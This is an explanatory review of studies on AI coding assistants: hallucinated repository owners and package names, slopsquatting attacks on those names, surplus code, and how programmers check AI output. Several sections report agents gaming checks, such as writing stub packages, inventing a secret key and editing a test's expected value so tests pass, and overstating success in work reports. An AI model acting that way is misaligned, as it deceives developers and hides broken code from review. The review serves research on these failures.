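A GitHub address contains the names of an owner and a project, as in `vectifyai/pageindex`. Developers often remember only the project name and ask an agent to "clone pageindex" (download a copy of it). The agent then has to find or guess the owner.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models without tools for the command to download each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about ten trending repositories from 2025, but only 0.9% of answers about five repositories from 2013–2018. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never named the right owner.

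Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since the models got a recent repository right only if it was created before their training data ended. Popularity may also contribute, because each older repository had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), while the recent ones had 8,000 to 51,000. A model released today may well get these ten repositories right but fail on ones created this month.

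Assistants that developers actually use did better if they searched the web:

| Setting | Runs with a web search | Wrong owner, recent repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Six models without tools | None | 92.4% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Cursor CLI with two GPT and two Gemini models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |

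The rates for Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI exclude runs that didn't produce a usable address, which made up 43% of the Gemini CLI runs. An address with the wrong owner doesn't always cause an error. In about a fifth of all Gemini CLI runs, the address led to a real repository other than the one the user wanted.

### Whether tools reduce invented names

Searching the web greatly helps agents identify repository owners. In a further experiment with three models in Cursor CLI, 6.6% of the addresses were wrong when the agent had searched first, compared with 99.1% when it hadn't. The agents decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But since almost every address given without a search was wrong, it's hard to see what else could explain the difference.

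Giving agents a search tool isn't enough, because they didn't use it in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Whether they searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. When asked to clone one repository, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash searched almost every time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and GPT-5.2 in none. Another repository shared its name with other projects, and all three models often chose the wrong one even after searching.

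The evidence on packages is much weaker. For *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to eleven models. Park then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented packages and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many packages as the plain models. Cursor, which had extra tools for web search and up-to-date documentation, invented the fewest.

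Choosing the ten worst tasks exaggerates the improvement, because part of their bad result was chance and the plain models would probably have done better on a second attempt too. The counts are also doubtful. Park's example of an invented module, `opentelemetry`, is the real import name of the Python version of OpenTelemetry. The overview of the tasks also includes a library name that Park later treats as invented, so some requests may have supplied the false name.

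In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), three agents given ordinary instructions ran install commands for invented packages in about 1–3% of cases. Churilov found an invented package in a similar share of single answers (2.2–3.4%), but the tasks and models differed too much to compare the two rates.

Tools plausibly help models avoid inventing package and function names, but nobody seems to have measured the benefit properly. A fair test would give the same model the same requests with and without tools, then count the invented names in its first draft and in its final code.

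Agents may have few chances to add an invented package to finished work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, which are changes proposed to a project. But this doesn't count packages that an agent tried to install and then abandoned, and a malicious package could do its damage before the agent abandoned it.

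### Fake packages that make the tests pass

Running the code reveals a missing package only if the agent doesn't create a fake one. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) studied agents that set up projects so that their tests can run. Matter built four small repositories that each needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain. For example, one package was on a password-protected private server, and another was available only inside a company's network. The correct response was to report that setup was impossible.

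Instead, the agents usually wrote a stub, a stand-in with the right names but without the real functionality. Suppose a project uses a private package called `claims` to check insurance forms, and its only test is that `claims.validate` accepts a valid form. An agent could make the test pass by creating this file:

```python
# claims.py
def validate(form):
    return True
```

The import now works and the function exists, so a check for missing names would find nothing wrong. But the program would accept every form, including fraudulent ones. Unlike the invention in the compression example, this one helps the agent follow its instructions, because it makes the tests pass.

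Matter tested two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. In the first runs, with four models, almost every agent wrote a stub, and both systems reported success. Repo2Run checks only that the test files load, not that the tests pass, so a stub with the right names is enough. Later, Matter ran Qwen3.5-Plus on more realistic versions of two of the repositories. The tests passed in 15 of 16 runs with each system, which was possible only if the agent had faked the package or changed the tests.

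The agents had no such trouble with a control repository, which they could set up by running a preparation script described in its documentation. They succeeded in every graded run, and none reported that the setup was impossible. SetupX also did well on three real projects from which Matter had removed a component, because it found the missing parts in public sources. In a fourth project, a test required a secret key that wasn't available anywhere. The agent made up a key and changed the expected value in the test to match it.

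#### What stopped the agents from faking packages

Telling the agent not to create fake packages did not reliably stop it. When Matter added an explicit ban to SetupX's prompt, 15 of 24 runs still produced a fake package, compared with all 16 without the ban. In a later experiment with the same ban, all 12 runs produced one. In one log, the agent mentions the ban and then describes writing the package as "the expected environment setup".

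Matter then built a simpler agent to compare remedies on two impossible repositories. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests, which again means the agent cheated.

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans stand-in packages | 14 | 3 |
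| That policy and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Ban on stand-ins directly in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Ban in the prompt, reporting tool, and the run ends after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was provided by itself. With only the ban in the prompt, Qwen rarely cheated, but it didn't report the problem either. The 13 runs in which it didn't cheat continued to the 60-step limit. With the full combination, 15 of its 16 runs ended in a report.

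The combination was harder to apply to the existing systems. In SetupX, it worked fully only when the model could report a problem through a built-in tool call instead of a text command. In Repo2Run, Matter also had to replace the prompt, which strongly emphasised passing the tests, and remove a reminder to run them that followed every step.

These experiments were small and used artificial repositories, and most tested a single model. They measure what an agent does when it cannot complete its task honestly, but not how often such situations occur. Still, many companies have private packages, so an agent could realistically lack the right password.

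### When the agent's report doesn't match its work

A developer who reads only the summary might learn that all tests pass, which would be true even with the fake `claims` package. Yang, He and colleagues measured how often such summaries go beyond the evidence in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). They randomly selected sessions from logs that developers had agreed to publish and took one work report from each. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the records of the agent's actions, and another checked the result.

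A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went further than they justified, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their automatic checker imply that about a fifth of the claims they could settle were unfaithful.

To find out what goes wrong, they also studied 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent then admitted the problem:

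| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The report said "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but the agent had pushed the change to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The report gave 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The report said a tool prints no completion message in trial mode, but the user had output showing that it does. |
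| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The report called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem. They may not apply to reports in general, since users are more likely to notice some problems than others. For example, a failed fix is obvious when the error comes back, but a wrong explanation may never cause visible trouble.

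In one of the misreported observations, the agent said in its summary that it had added tooltips, which are small pop-up explanations, in seven places. For one of them, a chart button, it had imported the tooltip component but never used it. A linter or a developer reading the code could have noticed the unused import.

The agent's summary is a poor substitute for the code. The tests and health checks in it may be real, but the reader can't tell whether they cover the right version, the real package or the whole task. Another agent that continues the work may also take the summary as fact.

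Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). The time excludes the gaps before each user message, when the developer might be reading or checking the work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some were probably annoyed about the broken software rather than the false report.

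False reports also make up a growing share of developers' complaints. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work, and 17.8% involved faulty code. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose while the share involving faulty code fell. Problems that developers never noticed, or fixed without comment, don't appear in these figures.

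A second model can check the summary against the log. Yang and colleagues first simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, which any developer with access to the log could do. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its warnings were right. Their purpose-built checker found 87%, and 91% of its warnings were right.

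## Evidence from public registries and repositories

Benchmarks and experiments measure what assistants do in tests. Public registries and code repositories provide evidence of whether anyone then registers the invented names and how much unneeded code gets into real projects.

### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`. The tool is part of the `huggingface_hub` package, so the install command is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that AI models kept suggesting `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, although PyPI had no package with that name.

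In December 2023, Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), he reports that it had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months and that several large companies used or recommended it in their public repositories. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February 2024 the false command was in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project.

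Automated systems download new packages to copy or scan them, so Lanyado also uploaded a control package, `blabladsa123`, that nobody would install on purpose. He doesn't give the control's download count, so readers can't check how he reached his figure. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December and March and describes their cause as unclear.

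It is especially hard to establish what caused the downloads because `huggingface-cli` is the real tool's name, so a developer could easily guess the wrong install command without AI. Others may have copied it from Alibaba's instructions. Once Lanyado registered the package, pip installed it instead of returning the error that would have alerted them. The case shows that an outsider can register a name that models suggest and get many downloads, but not how many resulted from a model's advice.

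### One invented name in 237 repositories

The name `react-codeshift`, the blend of two real npm packages described earlier, spread through instructions for coding agents. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found it while searching GitHub for `npx` commands that refer to unpublished packages. The `npx` command can download and run an npm package in one step. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports that 237 repositories referred to `react-codeshift` by the time he registered the name on January 14, 2026. He published an empty package to keep attackers from using the name.

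Eriksen traced all the references to a single commit, or recorded change, from October 17, 2025. The commit added 47 "agent skills", which are instruction files that agents load for particular kinds of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two contained the false command. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of the original project. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone else had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

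The figure of 237 therefore counts copies of one mistake. Better models alone would not remove the name, because agents can read it in existing files.

The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen says packages like this normally get 60–100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on the first day and none after that. He concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible, since the command appeared mainly in files written for agents, but download counts can't distinguish agents from curious people or other security researchers.

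### What download counts leave out

A registry's download count measures requests for a file, not people or working installations. A project that reinstalls its packages for every automated test can produce many downloads by itself. A control package helps estimate background traffic, but it can't show where the remaining users found the name.

Even a malicious package is hard to link to AI recommendations. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes a malicious npm package, `unused-imports`, which is easy to confuse with the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. In early February 2026 it still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests that some developers may be following AI recommendations, while others may have found the name in old documentation or have another package that depends on it. She also says that Aikido can't prove why attackers choose such names.

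Not every unpublished package name comes from a model. Eriksen began this research after he found an instruction to run `npx mikro-orm-esm` in the documentation for MikroORM, a database library. npm had no such package, as he explains in *npx Confusion*. An unregistered name in a repository is therefore not enough evidence to blame AI. The evidence that a model invented `react-codeshift` is stronger because Eriksen found the generated file that introduced the name.

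### How often someone registers an invented name

Lanyado and Eriksen each studied a name they had already noticed. Churilov followed all 2,282 names his five models invented in April 2026. By November 7, someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%.

He had also accidentally published some invented names, so he could examine whether publishing them makes people register them. The list of names that all five models invented became public on April 30, a day after he sent it privately to the security teams at PyPI and Socket, and stayed public until November. People registered 1 of the 104 names in his corrected version of this list (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%).

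Names that every model invents may attract registrations for reasons other than publication, such as being more obvious. For the main comparison, Churilov therefore used unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, and compared names of similar length and frequency. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

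The study could have missed a substantial effect. With groups this small, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if publication increased the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The observed interval is somewhat more informative because it excludes increases above 2.5 percentage points, but the data would still fit a tripling of the rate from 1% to 3%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and Churilov found one public copy of the repository. A widely shared list might have a different effect.

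#### What was in the registered packages

One of the 25 newly registered packages carried malware, and npm removed it from its registry. Two others were empty, including the one from the published list. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the remaining 22, so some of them may also carry malware.

It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were related to AI. Developers often publish packages with plausible names, and some will happen to match names that a model invented. A comparison with equally plausible names that no model had suggested would help, but Churilov didn't have one.

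Besides the 25 new registrations, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. npm has replaced those 13 packages with placeholders that it controls, and Socket judged one such placeholder unexploitable when it reviewed Churilov's earlier list. Churilov's description of such names as natural targets for slopsquatting therefore seems too strong for the ones on npm.

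A malware record doesn't prove that an attacker was targeting AI users. The attacker may have chosen the name as a misspelling of a real package's name. Some records also come from researchers testing security for a reward. According to OpenSourceMalware, these researchers accounted for 25–41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, the database Churilov used, between October 2024 and January 2025.

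### Faults that assistants leave in repositories

Repository studies provide little evidence about invented imports, because linters give the same warning for an invented package as for a real one that isn't installed. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) excludes warnings about unresolved imports for this reason. Undefined variables and unused code are easier to count.

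The largest such count comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran linters and a security scanner on the changed files before and after each commit, then counted the new warnings.

Researchers found 23,856 undefined variables or references in commits by AI coding assistants. For example, the coding agent Devin added `cache=cache` to a function call in the web-scraping project Firecrawl, although no variable called `cache` existed there. The call would raise a `NameError` whenever it ran, but the mistake remained for 42 days before a maintainer fixed it. Only 0.5% of the commits introduced any correctness problem, and most of those problems were undefined names.

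Unneeded code was more widespread. The researchers counted 17,376 unused imports and 24,357 unused arguments in Python, plus 28,272 unused variables or parameters in JavaScript and TypeScript. These made up about 14% of the 484,366 problems they found. There was about one unused Python import for every 17 commits, although many commits may not have involved Python. Only 9.1% of commits introduced a problem of any kind.

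Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so these figures don't show whether assistants leave more unneeded code than people do. They did find that the assistants introduced 432,748 code smells, a category of maintenance problems that includes unused code, and removed 439,817. This comparison somewhat favours the assistants, because a new problem counted only if it was on a changed line, but an old one could count as fixed if the assistant had simply deleted the code around it.

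In a manual check of 99 detected problems, about 86% were genuine. Of the problems the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository. Some disappeared quickly, such as an unused variable that a maintainer of the document tool Stirling-PDF removed the day after Claude added it.

### Unused parameters in human and generated functions

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares assistants with people more directly, using human and AI versions of the same functions. The human versions, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java, came from public GitHub projects. Three models each wrote a version from the function's docstring, the short description inside it. The ChatGPT versions came from an existing dataset made with GPT-3.5 in April 2023. The researchers generated the others with DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder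 32B, then ran Pylint on the Python code and a similar tool on the Java code.

The table gives the Python results:

| Who wrote the code | Unused arguments | All warnings counted | Average lines per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | Under about 90,000 | 429,247 | 12.7 |
| ChatGPT | 32,992 | 185,110 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 111,703 | 319,643 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 213,264 | 574,916 | 4.5 |

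Cotroneo and colleagues don't report how many arguments the human developers left unused, but their totals for broader categories imply at most 90,000. DeepSeek and Qwen therefore left more arguments unused than the humans did, with Qwen leaving at least twice as many. ChatGPT may have left more or fewer. Almost half of the human warnings were about accessing members that are private by convention, which developers often do on purpose.

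The study's method probably created many of the unused arguments, because the researchers gave DeepSeek and Qwen the original function's first line, including all its parameters. For example, if that line is `def download(url, retries):` and the docstring says only "Download a page", a model may write code that fetches the page once and ignores `retries`. Pylint then reports an unused argument because the model left out the code that should have used it, not because the model added the argument.

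The researchers say ChatGPT's prompts contained only the docstring, which may be why its count is so much lower. Unused arguments in this study are therefore weak evidence that models write surplus code. The generated functions were at most about half as long as the human ones.

The Java results show surplus code more clearly. DeepSeek's functions contained 37,986 statements that print text directly to the screen, a common way to debug a program. Qwen's contained 13,329 and ChatGPT's 10,428. Warnings about such statements weren't among the most common for human code.

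Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the comparison to C and 787,562 functions. They again found that unused parameters were characteristic of generated code. They also tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and about two-thirds of its answers had some kind of defect. But they had chosen those tasks because earlier code for them had many problems, so the rate doesn't represent ordinary tasks. Neither study is a good source on unused imports, because imports usually sit at the top of a file, outside any function.

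### Duplicate functions and unneeded edits

Code can be unneeded even if the program uses it. An agent may write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job, and a linter won't flag the new function because other code calls it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, searched 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, for new functions that duplicated existing ones. They used a model to compare the functions' meanings and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference.

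The agents' score was 1.87 times as high, but they didn't necessarily duplicate 1.87 times as much code. A pull request with more new functions has more chances of a close match. The low averages suggest that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they contained no new functions. If agents add functions more often than people, they would score higher even without copying more. The result also comes from a single project.

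A plausible reason agents duplicate code is that they don't look for what already exists. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents worked on a series of requests in the same project. They read 83.6% of the relevant existing code for the first request but only 35.4% for the fifth.

#### How much of a patch is needed

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) classified pieces of code in agents' solutions to two sets of programming tasks as needed or unneeded. About 26% were unneeded in SWE-bench Verified and 24% in DeepSWE. The agents introduced most of the unneeded code (83% and 72%, respectively) while writing the fix itself, rather than leaving it behind after debugging.

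Developers also write unneeded code, which made up an average of 21.5% of their own solutions to 103 tasks (95% interval about 18–25%). The comparison with agents is approximate because the agents' figures pool code from all tasks, but it gives little reason to think the gap is large.

Agents can do worse when there is nothing to fix. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Anthropic models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. In 25 runs each without outside help, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16, Sonnet 5.5 in all 25 and Fable 5.1 in 20. Fable deleted the new feature in its other five runs. When the agents had an external checker that reported no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

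*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found similar behaviour on a larger sample of 60 codebases. When repeatedly asked to improve the code, all five models kept editing even when it needed no further changes. Most of the edits were superficial and made the code longer. Developers may therefore get less unneeded code by asking an agent to fix a specific fault than by asking for general improvements.

### Warnings after projects adopted Cursor

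Small amounts of surplus code may matter more as they accumulate. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, identified by their Cursor configuration files, and 1,380 similar projects matched to them that had no such files. It compares how the two groups changed over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes trends that affect both groups, but it assumes that the groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor.

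| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Code warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |

The intervals follow from the published standard errors. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this increase disappeared after two months. The rise in warnings persisted, as did the rise in complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow.

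The warnings cover reliability, security and maintenance problems, so the increase doesn't measure unused code. Much of the increase seems to come from having more code. In a second model that accounts for codebase size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. So Cursor may have given developers more code to check without making each line more likely to cause a warning.

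The increase in duplicated lines wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the crewAI result, because He and colleagues used a tool that looks for long blocks of nearly identical code and would miss two functions that do the same job but are written differently.

These projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and they used versions of Cursor from 2024 and 2025. The study compares Cursor with whatever developers were already using. Of the 806 projects, 382 showed signs of other AI tools, and the comparison projects may have used them too. Randomized experiments provide better evidence on whether such tools save time.

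### Unknown authors and missing faults

It is hard to tell who wrote code in a public repository. Liu and colleagues relied on signatures that assistants leave in commits, such as an author name or email address. But a developer can turn these signatures off, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out, and the commit will then look human. If a study counts a lot of AI-written code as human, it will tend to underestimate the difference between the two.

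A signed commit may also contain a person's work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) notes that the records in AIDev, a widely used collection of agents' pull requests, don't show how people and agents collaborated on each one. A developer might have rewritten half of the code or accepted it unread. Cotroneo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing functions of known origin, but nobody had reviewed the generated ones or used them in a project.

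Developers and their tools remove many faults before code is committed. An invented package usually causes an error before the developer or agent commits the code, and many editors can remove unused imports automatically. Reviewers may catch more before a project merges the change. Repository counts therefore probably understate how often assistants produce these faults, especially invented packages. Human code goes through some of the same checks, so the effect on comparisons between human and assistant code is harder to predict.

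The timing of a count also affects its result. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. When developers or agents later removed functions and other named pieces of code, the median time to removal was 3 days for code introduced by agents and 34 days for code introduced by people. A count made a month after the code was added would miss much of what agents added and someone soon deleted.

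The amount of human checking before a merge is also uncertain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71% of agents' pull requests, but in 58% of those, all the reviewers were agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, and a repository doesn't record that.

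## Observations of programmers checking AI suggestions

Public repositories contain the code that developers kept but little evidence of how they checked it, so researchers watch programmers use an assistant or ask them afterwards what they did. Two of the most detailed studies date from 2022, when Copilot mainly completed code at the cursor. Assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the timings are out of date, but programmers probably still have many of the same habits.

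### What programmers did with a completion

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) recorded 20 people as they worked with Copilot for about 20–40 minutes and talked through what they were doing. Fifteen were from academia and five from industry, and nine had used Copilot before. The tasks were in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java.

How carefully programmers checked a suggestion depended largely on whether they already knew what to write. Those who had the next line in mind compared the suggestion with it, looking for an expected function name or a familiar structure such as a loop. They decided quickly and tended to reject long suggestions. One participant dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Programmers who didn't know how to proceed read the code line by line, ran it, relied on the editor's type checker, or looked up the documentation.

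One participant, unsure which arguments the plotting function `plt.hist` takes, accepted Copilot's version and then checked the arguments in the documentation. Another never ran their Rust program, although the task came with a test case, because the editor reported type errors in the background. They said they would have run the code a lot in Python.

The study also records a case in which Copilot invented a name, suggesting a call to `handshake()`. The participant accepted it, checked whether the function existed, found that it didn't, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`, apparently without losing concentration. Two participants often accepted plausible names and then checked them like this. A participant said of one such name, "I could have been fooled". Barke and colleagues didn't count how many invented names Copilot suggested or how many the participants missed, so the case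 doesn't show how often such checks succeed.

Some checks gave weaker evidence than the participants thought. Copilot could show up to ten suggestions side by side, and one participant trusted an unfamiliar networking method because every suggestion they looked at used it. The method may well have been real, but agreement between suggestions doesn't prove it, since models can repeat an invented name across suggestions.

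An error doesn't always lead the programmer to the fault, either. In one session, Copilot's code opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant couldn't find the cause, spent a long time on an unrelated addition and never finished the task. Barke and colleagues also watched five livestreams of programmers using Copilot. One streamer lost time to a baffling bug caused by unneeded code in a suggestion, which they had forgotten to delete.

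### How long the checking took

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured more directly how programmers spent their time. In their study, 21 programmers from one large organisation used the August 2022 version of Copilot on a task of up to about 20 minutes. Right afterwards, each participant watched a recording of the session and labelled every short segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion.

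On average, the participants spent 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code (14.1%). The share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, but only one participant spent less than 10% of the session this way. An average session lasted 12 minutes and included about 49 suggestions, which works out to roughly three seconds of thinking or verifying per suggestion.

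The 22.4% figure includes time spent on suggestions that the programmer then rejected. It leaves out running and debugging code, looking up documentation and editing suggestions, which had separate labels. Each segment could have only one label, and typing took priority, so a segment in which someone checked a suggestion and then started typing counted entirely as typing. The total time spent checking was therefore probably higher.

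Mozannar and colleagues had no comparison group working without Copilot, so their study can't show how much of this time, if any, Copilot added. Without it, the programmers would still have spent time checking their own code or examples from the web. More than half of the participants had never used Copilot before. The figure describes early completion tools reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate of how much time developers spend checking suggestions today.

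### Accepting now and checking later

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before fully checking it, intending to check it later. Participants labelled 61 segments this way. Some wanted to see the code in its normal colouring instead of grey. Others were waiting for Copilot to finish, since it often suggested one line at a time.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a class for logistic regression, a statistical method. In simplified form, Copilot first suggests this:

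```python
class LogisticRegression:
    def __init__(self, X, y):
        self.X = X
        self.y = y
        self.cost_history = [self.cost()]
```

When Copilot suggests the call to `self.cost()`, the class has no `cost` method. Copilot suggests one a few lines later, and that method calls `hypothesis()`, which doesn't exist yet either. At first, the programmer can't tell whether Copilot has invented the name `cost` or is about to define it. Accepting the line and carrying on is a sensible way to find out, but if the definition never appears and the programmer forgets to check, Python won't raise an error until something creates a `LogisticRegression` object.

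Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking them first, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. The two groups of suggestions were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference. The unchecked suggestions may have been worse, or the programmers may have accepted them as rough drafts they meant to change. In just over half of cases, programmers who put off a check verified a suggestion next. The sessions were too short to show how many unchecked lines would survive in a real project.

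Because of this habit, the share of suggestions that developers accept is a poor measure of how many they approve of. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) summarises a small study by Sabouri and colleagues that found an acceptance rate of 82%, with only 52% remaining in the final code.

### Knowing that the code is AI-written

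*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people check code differently when they know where it came from. The researchers gave 28 people from a university community, mostly students, three small Java projects containing code from Copilot: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management program. They had chosen prompts that made Copilot produce faulty code, with 12 bugs in total. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. An eye tracker and an editor plug-in recorded what all the participants looked at and did.

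Most of the bugs were wrong logic or wrong values, such as a missing case or an incorrect default, and none was an invented package. In the zoo program, Copilot's code for creating a lion dealt with feathers when it should have set a fur colour. Tang and colleagues class this as use of the wrong component, which leaves open whether the method existed for lions.

Of the 14 participants who weren't told about Copilot, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code. The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the uninformed group. They did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also looked at the screen for about 23% longer in total, spent 28% less time reading the task instructions and reported more effort.

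This evidence is encouraging but weak. The difference in repairs was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the researchers made many comparisons, so one or two results like this could arise by chance. Several other differences, such as more searching through the code and more use of Copilot, were not statistically significant.

One conclusion also seems to contradict the data. Tang and colleagues say that the informed group paid more attention to the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts. But they report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments in that group, which would mean the opposite. The ratios were only about 0.2, and people usually look at code for longer than at comments, so the researchers may have labelled the ratio the wrong way round.

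All the participants knew their job was to find and fix faults, so the study doesn't show whether a label would make a busy developer check code they expect to work. A developer who has just asked an assistant for code already knows where it came from. Labels would matter more to a colleague who reviews the code later, especially since developers can turn off the signatures that assistants leave in commits.

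### More running and less reading

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed coding sessions by 76 people, recruited mostly from software engineering courses. Participants had 25 minutes for either a Python task with GitHub's API or a Java task with a database. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant, and most of them chose ChatGPT, while the other 14 worked without AI. Each participant then divided a recording of their session into intervals and labelled what they had been doing.

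In the group with AI, the share of intervals spent running code was 9.6 percentage points higher, the share spent reading was 14.6 points lower, and the share involving a search engine was 24.6 points lower. Participants often pasted in the assistant's code, ran it without trying to understand it, and went on to the next step if it seemed to work.

Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to groups at random, though. They put people who had rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so the two groups may have differed in skill or working habits. Nobody in that group finished the whole task, so they may also have had less working code to run.

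The task results suggest that a successful run is not enough to show that code is correct. The researchers designed the tasks to produce clear output so that participants could see whether their code worked. Of the 62 participants with AI, 32 finished every step, but only 10 got every step right. When code fails, people may also look for the cause in the wrong place. One participant first thought their laptop was broken and spent three minutes checking it before suspecting ChatGPT's code.

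#### What scientists say they check

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) provides evidence from real work, but it relies on self-reports instead of observation. In a survey in July and August 2025, scientists who write code described one recent task for which they had used AI and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Almost all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 62% used ChatGPT as their main tool. The table shows the most common checks, followed by some of the rarer ones. Each scientist could describe more than one check.

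| Check | Share of 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

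These are minimum figures, since people don't mention everything they do. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may well have looked at the output too. But some may have exaggerated how carefully they checked.

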